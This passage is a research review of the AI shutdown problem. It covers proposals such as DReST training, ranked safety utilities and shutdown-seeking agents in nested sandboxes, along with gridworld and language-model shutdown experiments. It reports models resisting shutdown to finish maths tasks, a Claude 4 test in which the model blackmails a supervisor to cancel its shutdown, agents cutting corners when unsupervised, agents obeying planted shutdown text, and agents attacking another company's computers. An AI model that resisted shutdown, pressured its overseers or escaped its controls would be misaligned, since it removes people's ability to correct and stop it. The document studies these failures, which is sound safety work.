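The fourth step has exceptions. If the shutdown button sits on the most convenient site for a paperclip factory, a neutral agent will build there, just as the safely interruptible robot disabled its switch to collect litter. Thornley suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by accident.

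A harder exception arises when an agent treats its own survival as evidence. Suppose an agent that had resisted shutdown and survived for two steps would conclude that it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting is then better if the agent lives for two steps and worse if it lives for one, so neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. An agent resisting for this reason would therefore resist only slightly, which in his example raises its chance of surviving the first step from 0.1 to 0.1001. This makes successful resistance unlikely, but it is weaker than the claim that the agent won't resist.

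Another worry is that an agent with gaps in its preferences might fill them in. Someone could lead it through a series of trades that leave it paying for something it could have had for free, so it would have a reason to remove the gaps in advance. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

### Training an agent not to mind

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proposed a way to train for POST and tested it in gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent collects coins until it shuts down. In a typical grid, shutdown comes after two steps, but stepping on a certain square delays it by one step. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 if it doesn't delay shutdown and a coin worth 4 if it does.

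Two scores measure the result, where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l:

- Neutrality score = −Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l)
- Usefulness score = Σ Pr(l) × (coins expected at length l ÷ most coins possible at length l)

An agent that steps on the delay square half the time and collects the best coin in each case scores 1 on both neutrality and usefulness. An agent that always steps on the square and collects the coin worth 4 also scores 1 on usefulness, but 0 on neutrality.

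To train for both, the agent plays the same grid many times, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. Thornley and colleagues call this *discounted reward for same-length trajectories*, or DReST. For a coin of value c, the reward is:

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most coins it could collect at this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of the longer run, since collecting the maximum counts as 1 at either length. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.8, and the agent has chosen the long run twice. On the third run, collecting the maximum earns 0.8 if it chooses long again and 0.8⁻¹ = 1.25 if it chooses short. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate, and the best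 it can do is choose each length with equal probability.

In this first test, simple agents that stored their policies in tables learned to be both useful and neutral. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then asked whether agents with neural networks would behave the same way in grids they had not seen. They trained agents for 100 million steps with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with an ordinary reward for coins. The agents played each grid 32 times in a row under DReST. The scores on unseen grids, averaged over five training runs, were:

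| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The DReST agents also scored higher on usefulness, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the random choices may have kept the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely.

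The neutrality scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that picked one of two lengths 79 percent of the time would score 0.74. Such an agent has no preference under the behavioral definition, since it sometimes picks the other length, but it clearly favors one. The argument that an indifferent agent won't give anything up to change its odds is much less convincing for an agent like this.

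These grids also didn't test the step from POST to neutrality, because the agents chose a length outright. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested that step with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After DReST training on written choices between short and long runs, the models could make late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score for either shutdown time. In one example, a model drafts a speech for a mayor. If it leaves the shutdown time alone, it has a 60 percent chance of early shutdown with a speech scoring 4 and a 40 percent chance of late shutdown with a speech scoring 9, an average of 6. If it interferes, it has a 30 percent chance of early shutdown with a 3 and a 70 percent chance of late shutdown with an 8, an average of 6.5. A neutral model leaves the shutdown time alone, because the speech then scores higher whether shutdown comes early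 or late.

Training roughly halved the average probability of interfering. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Interfering was the more likely choice on over half of the prompts for each model before training, and on almost none afterwards. The models had not trained on this kind of choice, yet their behavior changed, though neutrality requires a probability of 0. Llama also became reluctant to influence its shutdown time when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it had partly learned a cruder rule against influencing shutdown time at all.

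The untrained Llama scored 0.71 on neutrality, close to the scores of the gridworld agents trained with PPO, yet it gave interfering an average probability of 0.42. A score of about 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that an agent would leave its shutdown time alone.

### The price of neutrality

Thorstad objects that the usefulness score leaves out a loss, because it compares an agent only with others whose runs have the same length. In his example, a game lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button because the extra time lets it collect both coins on the grid. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, no matter how many coins the longer game would bring.

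He compares its reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: you would rather have kept the money whether or not you go to jail, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley anticipated this comparison. The argument about taxes fails because the taxpayer would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A POST agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. But this reply doesn't remove the loss, because the agent's owner may well prefer the longer run with more coins.

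In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent collects 4 and a perfectly neutral one averages 3. If the larger coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. The neutral agent can lose at most half of what the ordinary agent collects when there are two lengths, and up to nine-tenths when there are ten.

In deployment, a neutral agent chooses between lotteries and wouldn't choose at random in this way. It would do worse in Thorstad's game, because it would never press the button if pressing used up a step in which it could collect coins. Its owners could still press the button for it. Thornley's second condition is meant to leave decisions about shutdown to people, and an agent that extended its own run whenever this seemed useful would be making those decisions itself. Thorstad therefore identifies a drawback of the condition, at least where people can't easily extend the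 run themselves.

A neutral agent can still work toward distant goals. Thornley imagines one that can either add $1 to its user's bank account now, or invest and add $3 at the next step if it is still running. Neutrality alone doesn't settle this choice, because taking the dollar is better if the agent is shut down before the next step and investing is better if it isn't. With some further assumptions, he derives a stronger rule, *Neutrality+*, under which the agent adds up an action's values across the possible shutdown times without using the actual probabilities of those times. Taking the dollar is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and investing is worth 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

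That is the right choice if the chance of early shutdown is 1 percent, as in his example. But the agent's calculation would be the same if the chance were 99 percent, when investing would bring the user only 3 cents on average. Designers can train the agent to give some lengths more weight than others, to make its choices more sensible. But they would have to fix those weights in advance, because an agent that adjusted them to the real chances of shutdown would no longer be ignoring those chances.

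### Ranked values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also changes what the agent wants, but he does so by adding goals that outrank its task. He proves that no single reward function can secure corrigibility in every environment where an agent can shut itself down, tamper with its reward, or earn reward from catastrophes. He therefore gives the agent five separate utilities, in order of importance:

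1. *Deference*: +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution*: a penalty for changing how well it could serve a range of other goals.
5. *Task*: the ordinary payoff, which must stay within a fixed bound.

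The agent maximizes a weighted sum of objectives, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the others. Nayebi proves that in a one-round version of the partially observable off-switch game, every optimal agent of this kind waits for the human, leaves the off switch working, and tells the truth.

In the earlier example of that game, an assistant ran code for old operating systems without asking its user. Payoffs ranged from −5 to 5. If deference has a weight of 24 and the task a weight of 1, acting without asking lowers the assistant's total payoff by 48, while the task can change that total by at most 10, so the assistant always asks. It can also send true messages, so it gains by telling the user which code it has, and she can then decide correctly.

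The result holds however erratic the human is, which is both a strength and a weakness. The self-driving car would let the toddler switch it off, even though the off-switch game showed that this made the trip worse. Nayebi's agent defers whether or not it expects to learn something, so it won't stop deferring once it has nothing left to learn.

The proof of deference is easy because the designers reward deference directly. Training an agent to have these utilities is harder. For agents that learn the utilities imperfectly, Nayebi proves that the chance of a failure is at most a constant multiple of the error. For the one-round game, this error includes the largest mistake in the learned utility over every possible course of events. A large mistake in a single case, like the sign error in Carey's robot, can therefore make the bound useless even if the agent is accurate almost everywhere else.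 Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, but also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever break the rules.

Obedience also doesn't guarantee a good result. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, counts a shutdown problem as solved only if people's expected utility is at least zero, and counts a system as shut down only if its subagents have stopped too. To meet the first standard, Nayebi has to assume that shutdown does no harm on average and that the human switches the agent off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown, a level of vigilance that the agent's design can't ensure.

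*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes making obedience to a shutdown instruction infinitely more important than any task, which removes the need for a bound on the task's value. If evading shutdown instead carried a penalty of 100, a robot would evade it for a task worth 101. The proposal uses *non-Archimedean* utilities, in which a large gain can outweigh any number of small ones. The robot first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties.

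The priority depends on what the person has asked for. If she tells a customer-service robot to shut down, it should do so however many refunds it could complete by staying on, but shutting down when she has told it to keep working would be disobedient. The robot therefore has no fixed preference for being on or off. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this simple idea would be hard for a robot to learn from examples of people's preferences.

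Benavoli and colleagues use incomplete preferences for a different purpose from Thornley, because the gaps are in the person's preferences. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better. Someone who can't compare the answers but has to choose may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The model then treats her as erratic, which in the off-switch game gives a robot less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues would let her decline to choose. Unlike the shutdown term, which concerns the robot's goals, this part of the proposal concerns its beliefs about people.

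Infinite priority causes a problem when outcomes are uncertain. A robot can almost always make itself slightly more likely to obey the next instruction, for example by checking its receiver once more. If it ranks options strictly by that probability, it will keep checking and never start on the refunds. Designers would have to treat very small differences as ties, which means deciding how much risk of disobedience to accept for a task.

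### An agent that wants to be switched off

The proposals discussed so far try to keep an agent from causing its own shutdown. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, instead gives the agent shutdown as its primary goal. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had proposed a similar design, and an earlier model by Martin, Everitt and Hutter had shown how an agent could seek its own shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that the agent in Martin, Everitt and Hutter's model shuts down immediately if it can, so it would do no work.

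To get useful work from an agent whose goal is to be shut down, designers make the shutdown button hard to reach. They can give the agent a useful task as a second goal to pursue if it fails to shut itself down, or promise to shut it down once it has done the task well. A weak system's best option is then to do the task, while a system strong enough to be dangerous can reach the button and shuts itself down.

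Conitzer describes two sandboxes, or closed computing environments, one inside the other. The AI works in the inner sandbox, and the shutdown button is just outside it. The builders make the outer sandbox as strong as they can. Any ability that would worry them should give the AI an easy way out of the inner one. For example, they could set up a public website that releases the AI from the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained free access to the internet, or could persuade a person to visit the page, would use that ability to shut itself down.

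The design concerns the agent's goals and deliberately violates the second of Thornley's conditions. Soares and colleagues had feared that an agent rewarded for shutdown might do harm to make its operators press the button. Conitzer would give the agent an easier way to get shut down, but he admits this may not be enough. The agent might build other systems to make sure it stays off, or delay its shutdown while it changes the world to suit its plan. It might also waste time on escape attempts, or finally succeed after people have come to depend on it.

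He sets out what a proof of safety would have to assume. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level at which:

- the AI can get out of the inner sandbox,
- developers test a system at or above that lower level, but still below the dangerous one, before they try anything stronger,
- that system immediately leaves and presses the button, and
- developers then stop building stronger systems.

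If all four hold, nobody builds a dangerous system, because an earlier one will have switched itself off and ended the attempt. Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong. The first requires developers to foresee every dangerous ability, and the second fails if abilities jump suddenly. The third requires solving the familiar problem of giving an AI the goal its designers intended. The fourth depends on the developers, who could respond to each shutdown by making the button harder to reach and restarting the system.

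## What experiments on interruption and shutdown have tested

Conitzer assumes that developers test each system while it is still too weak to be dangerous. The first tests of how agents respond to an off switch used very weak agents, which moved around a grid or balanced a pole. Later tests used language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants.

### A corridor with an off switch

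The best-known early test is the off-switch environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A robot can cross a warehouse through a corridor containing a cell where it may be interrupted, or take a longer route over a button that disables the interruption. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) wrote in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* that they always want the robot to take the corridor and risk the interruption.

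In the story behind the grid, operators stop the robot to keep it from colliding with other workers. But the grid contains no workers, and interruptions happen purely by chance.

The environment gives the robot a *reward* of −1 per step and 50 for reaching the goal. It also records a *performance* score, which the robot never observes. This score measures what the designers want and counts only episodes without an interruption.

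*AI Safety Gridworlds* gives the difference in performance between the two routes as only 4, presumably because the button adds four steps. If the direct route takes 10 steps, the routes compare like this:

| Route | Reward if not interrupted | Reward if interrupted | Average reward | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the corridor | 40 | −100 | −30 | 40 |
| Over the button | 36 | (cannot happen) | 36 | 36 |

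Disabling its off switch raises the robot's average reward by 66 and lowers its performance score by 4. The performance score makes this failure look small, because a robot that disables its switch in every episode still scores 36 out of a possible 40.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* acknowledges that the score also only roughly approximates Orseau and Armstrong's definition. A robot that could correctly predict which episodes would end in an interruption could behave in any way during them without lowering its score.

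The DeepMind researchers trained two then-recent kinds of agent, both with small neural networks. A2C adjusts its policy toward actions that brought more reward than expected. Rainbow is an elaborate version of Q-learning. Each agent trained for a million steps from 20 random starting points, and the researchers dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was sometimes unstable. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow went straight down the corridor.

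The researchers had expected this difference, because A2C is on-policy, while Rainbow is off-policy and can ignore actions that the override forced on it.

However, Rainbow passed only after two adjustments. The first changed which move it recorded during an interruption. The interruption replaced the robot's move left with a move up, which kept the robot in place, and the researchers had to change their program so that Rainbow recorded the move up. Rainbow could then learn that moving up from this cell leads nowhere, which is true with or without an interruption, and that moving left leads toward the goal. If it had recorded the intended move instead, pressing the button would have looked worthwhile.

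The second adjustment switched off a standard feature that lets Rainbow learn from the rewards of several steps in a row. Those rewards depend on the actions the agent actually took, so the feature would have made Rainbow partly on-policy.

The result therefore depended on both the algorithm and how the program recorded and used forced actions. This fits Langlois and Everitt's later finding that one version of Sarsa also leaves the switch alone, although it is on-policy. How a learner treats the switch depends on whether the override's actions enter its estimates of future reward.

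Although Rainbow was indifferent to its off switch, it behaved differently when a supervisor was away. In another environment of the collection, a robot can take a short cut over a tile that reduces its reward by 30 if a supervisor is present and by nothing if the supervisor is away. The designers want it to take the long way round in both cases, but Rainbow and A2C both learned to use the short cut when the supervisor was away.

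### A test that the uncertain robot would fail

The off-switch environment tests safe interruptibility, and its results provide no evidence about the off-switch game. No one in the grid has preferences that an agent could learn about, and neither agent tested was uncertain about its reward, although *AI Safety Gridworlds* mentions such uncertainty among the proposed solutions.

A robot designed according to the off-switch game would probably fail this test. The interruption cell works at random, like the lottery that replaced Alice, so an interruption gives the robot no information about whether it was doing harm. The robot would therefore disable the mechanism and earn 36 instead of −30. It would take the corridor only if it knew about the workers and believed that the interruptions protected them.

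The two results from 2016 therefore give opposite predictions for the same grid. A safely interruptible robot ignores interruptions regardless of their cause, while a robot from the off-switch game responds to the reason for them. A fair test of the off-switch robot would need a simulated person who sometimes has good reason to stop it.

### The cart-pole trials

Möhn's trials with Sarsa and Q-learning show how hard it can be to measure the bias that interruptions cause. Episodes ended when the cart carrying the pole rolled too far to the right, so a learner that avoided interruptions should have kept the cart further to the left.

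The first write-up, Möhn's *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, reported a strong effect. Sarsa spent four to six times as many steps on the left with interruptions as without them, and Q-learning two to three times as many. Möhn later marked the write-up as outdated because its conclusions did not hold up. In two of four further runs with Sarsa, the interrupted learner stayed closer to the line where the interruptions happened. Möhn also realised that an earlier way of counting steps would have made even a learner that ignored interruptions seem to avoid them.

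The revised trials used ten times as much data and left out every step after an uninterrupted cart had crossed the line. A small shift to the left remained, of less than 0.1 units, while the cart's position typically varied by about 0.4. Möhn suggested repeating the trials with an override that switches the learner to another policy, as in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme.

Neither the grid nor the cart-pole trials cover the case that makes the proofs difficult, in which interruptions become almost certain and the learner gets very few chances to learn what it is missing. Including that case would have tested the theorems more closely.

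### What a grid leaves out

Critics of gridworlds argue that they can show the shutdown problem but not a solution. Anyone who understands the off-switch environment can predict what a reward-maximizing agent will do there, so the results are seldom surprising. A solution might depend on detailed human feedback or on an agent with a rich model of the world, and an environment where a robot has only four possible moves is too simple to include either.

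Defenders reply that a method which fails on a grid cannot be trusted anywhere else. *AI Safety Gridworlds* similarly describes its environments as minimal safety checks. This argument works for safe interruptibility, because a learning algorithm that avoids interruptions on a small grid will probably do so elsewhere. It works less well for the off-switch game, which depends on how well a machine can interpret people, because a method for doing that might need more information than any small grid can supply.

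The critics also slightly underrate what researchers learned from the grids. Few people would have guessed that Rainbow's success depended on which of two moves it recorded, or that an on-policy algorithm could pass. Thornley and colleagues later used grids to test whether they could train agents to have no preference between short and long runs.

Passing such a test is still weak evidence of safety. As *AI Safety Gridworlds* points out, a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

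### Language models with an unfinished task

Unlike the agents on the grid, a language model can read about its own shutdown before it happens. It also takes its task from written instructions, so researchers can change the task by changing a sentence.

Schlatter and colleagues (2026), at Palisade Research, set up a conflict between finishing a task and shutting down. As Thorstad describes the experiment, they gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a notice that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

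OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable of the thirteen, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Schlatter and colleagues then added instructions about shutdown:

- When the instructions asked the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.
- When they added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs.
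- When they gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", Grok 4 resisted in 2 percent.

A plain instruction was enough for two of the three models, but the third needed a very emphatic one and still did not always comply.

### Clearer instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models were confused about what the user wanted. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they rebuilt the experiment and ran each of several versions 1,000 times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model ran the command immediately after the shutdown notice.

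| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning of a possible shutdown, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini after a wipe | 100% |
| No instruction about precedence, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

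This strict measure also counted a model as non-compliant if it tried to hand in its answers early, so the 7 percent in the first row doesn't mean that Gemini resisted shutdown in the other 93 percent of runs. Because Palisade Research had counted only successful resistance, the two sets of rates are not comparable.

Gemini's written reasoning supported the explanation that it was confused. In every run where it failed to comply after an advance warning, Gemini mentioned completing the maths task or keeping the work already done. It also considered that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle in a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning and in 89 percent of those with one, although there were far fewer non-compliant runs with the warning.

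The clearer instructions also explained how to comply. Gemini had sometimes done nothing after the notice, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. With the same instructions, o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini complied in all 500 runs.

A perfect record in 1,000 runs does not rule out rare failures. A model that resisted once in every 500 runs would have about a 13 percent chance of completing 1,000 without failing. The researchers acknowledged that more runs might reveal some resistance, and that it could return in a modified version of the environment. They also found that Palisade Research's clarified instructions worked less well than their own in the same environment, which shows how much the results depend on wording.

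They concluded that the experiment gives little evidence of a drive to survive. The fourth row of the table supports this conclusion, since a threat to wipe and replace the model should have triggered such a drive if the model had one. In their view, the results point to a risk of accidents, in which unclear instructions lead to harm that the user didn't intend and the model wasn't trained to cause.

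Omohundro and Russell's argument does not assume that an AI has a drive to survive. The coffee robot has no reason to resist shutdown after delivering the coffee, so the argument predicts the result in the last row of the table. Once the models had finished the maths, shutdown could no longer interfere with their task, and they accepted it every time.

A reader made much the same objection in the discussion below the post, arguing that the models did follow the reasoning that leads to resistance but gave explicit instructions more weight. Developers can write instructions only against the harmful shortcuts they think of. One of the researchers replied that the experiment shows only a narrow version of this reasoning, tied to one assigned task, and gives no evidence that training has made models protect themselves in general.

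Both sides and Palisade Research accept that the resistance to shutdown came largely from the task, but they disagree about what this implies for more capable systems. Resistance that comes from the task seems enough to justify concern, because people will mostly give such systems tasks that a shutdown would interrupt. It is also easier to correct than a general drive to survive, at least for models that reliably follow instructions about priorities.

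### What the experiments support

Thorstad draws a more sceptical conclusion. He accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but he gives four reasons why this is weak evidence that future ones would do so when a catastrophe was at stake:

1. Nothing in the maths task could cause serious harm.
2. It is a single study of a single task.
3. The problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen, Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually unsafe.
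4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the resistance with clearer instructions.

The first two are sound. A model that ignores a shutdown notice to finish some math problems might well obey one if continuing would kill people, and the experiment cannot show whether it would. The third is true only of the runs with explicit instructions, since three models resisted in nearly all runs without them. The fourth is incomplete because Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4. Their instructions worked for o3, but o3 had already almost stopped resisting under Palisade Research's simpler ones.

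Thorstad also describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 4. The model could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is closer to the original worry than the experiment with the maths task, because the model tried to prevent a planned shutdown by pressuring the person in charge of it. The model would fail Soares and colleagues' first two criteria, which are to tolerate shutdown and not to manipulate the programmers.

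### Newer models

*ShutdownMod* (2026) introduces a way to test shutdown in many more settings by inserting a shutdown request at different points in existing tests for AI agents or in records of real work. In most versions, the agent can verify that the request comes from someone authorized to make it. The study covered seven models and three sets of tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3 percent of cases in every setting. The smaller Qwen 3.8 27B failed in up to 11.7 percent of cases, with the highest rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of tasks. The low rates for the first two models are encouraging compared with the rates of 88 to 95 percent for the leading models of 2025, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The maths experiment gave the models no way to check where the notice came from.

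Without such a check, Qwen's refusal rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5 percent. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since an agent that cannot verify a request might be dealing with an intruder. But some agents carried on even after verifying the request, and the reasons in their output included giving priority to unfinished work. The maths experiment showed the same conflict between finishing a task and obeying a request to stop, but in a narrower range of tasks.

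*ShutdownMod* also tested the opposite failure, in which an agent obeys a false shutdown request. When the researchers planted such a request in the material an agent was working on, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Anyone who could add text to a web page that such an agent reads could therefore switch it off. Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents to be interruptible only in the ways their designers specify, and an agent that obeys planted requests does not meet that requirement.

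Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Gemini's remarks about a possible puzzle suggest that some of its behaviour in the maths experiment was a response to an artificial situation. *ShutdownMod* found that models were less likely to recognise tests based on real conversations with software developers than those based on constructed tasks. Tests based on real conversations are therefore a better guide to what a model would do in ordinary use.

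### Which formal account fits

Neither of the 2016 results describes what the language models did. Interruptions can bias what a model learns during training, but the researchers in the maths experiment did not train the models. When they changed a few sentences, the same model's compliance rose from 7 percent of runs to 100 percent.

Training may have contributed in another way, by rewarding models for finishing tasks. Interruptions don't cause this habit, so a developer could remove all their effects from a model's training and the model would still learn that unfinished work earns no reward.

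The off-switch game seems more promising because the models were apparently uncertain about what the user wanted, but in the game such uncertainty makes a robot defer. Suppose that finishing the problems is worth 1 to the user if she wants the answers and −10 if she wants the machine off, and that stopping is worth 0. If *q* is the probability that she wants it off, finishing is worth (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, which is positive only if *q* is below 1/11. A robot that maximized her expected utility would therefore stop even if it put the chance that she meant the shutdown notice at only 10 percent.

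Models that resisted in about nine runs out of ten either gave a very low probability to the user meaning it or did not weigh the stakes in this way. The set-up also lacked the central feature of the off-switch game, a person who sees the robot's proposal and decides whether to allow it. The notice was automatic, and a model that treated it as part of a puzzle had no reason to treat it as evidence of anyone's wishes.

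The older instrumental argument and Thornley's first theorem fit better, because both trace resistance to a preference for staying on. An agent has that preference while its task is unfinished and loses it once the task is done. An instruction that puts shutdown above everything else reverses the preference. This is an informal version of the ranked goals proposed by Nayebi and by Benavoli and colleagues. Grok 4's remaining 2 percent is an example of what can happen when a system follows a ranking imperfectly.

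Even this match with Thornley's theorem is loose. The theorem is about an agent with settled preferences, whereas these models changed their behavior drastically with the wording of a prompt. His second condition is that an agent should neither prevent nor cause its shutdown, and the maths experiment tested only whether models prevented it. Complying meant running the command that switched the model off, so a model that was eager to be switched off would have had a perfect score.

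### A wider meaning of interruptibility

In May 2026, researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. Their definition of interruptibility, under which operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent that cannot tamper with the controls, is much wider than the definition of 2016. It also leaves something out:

| | Orseau and Armstrong, 2016 | Singapore, 2026 |
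|---|---|---|
| What the definition describes | The policy an agent learns | What operators can do to a running agent |
| Pausing or redirecting the agent | Yes, through the interruption policy | Yes |
| Stopping it for good | No | Yes |
| Reversing what it has done | No | Yes |
| Protection against tampering | No | Yes |
| When interruptions must work | With a probability that tends to 1 | At any point |
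| Learning without distortion | Yes | Not mentioned |

A robot can meet either definition without meeting the other. The warehouse robot that has settled on sorting boxes could meet the 2026 definition if it could not reach its switch. The coffee robot that crosses the floor tile on every trip meets the 2016 definition but fails the 2026 one, because it disables its switch each time.

The guidance accompanying the 2026 definition puts the controls outside the agent's reasoning, so a shutdown request that the agent reads and then obeys would not be enough, however often the agent complied. The experiments on language models therefore measure how often an agent cooperates, not whether it is interruptible in this sense. Cooperation matters most if the outside controls fail or the agent can get around them.

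The most demanding addition is reversing what the agent has already done. Switching off an agent doesn't restore the files it has deleted or recall the messages it has sent. Some companies propose grouping an agent's actions so that operators can undo each group as a unit, and the guidance makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reverting the agent's effects. The 2016 model doesn't include reversal, because an interruption in that model changes only what the agent does next.

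The newer definition also has to cover systems with many parts. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that stopping a system depends on institutions as much as on technology. Somebody needs the authority and evidence to justify a stop, and a stop in one place may leave the activity running in another. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases he retained, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly the technical means in cases involving agentic systems, and mostly somebody with the legal authority in cases of economic or informational harm.

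One of his examples is from July 2026, when about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents under test attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. With so many agents, even a low rate of non-compliance matters. If each of 1,200 agents had a 0.3 percent chance of ignoring a shutdown request, an average of three or four would keep running.
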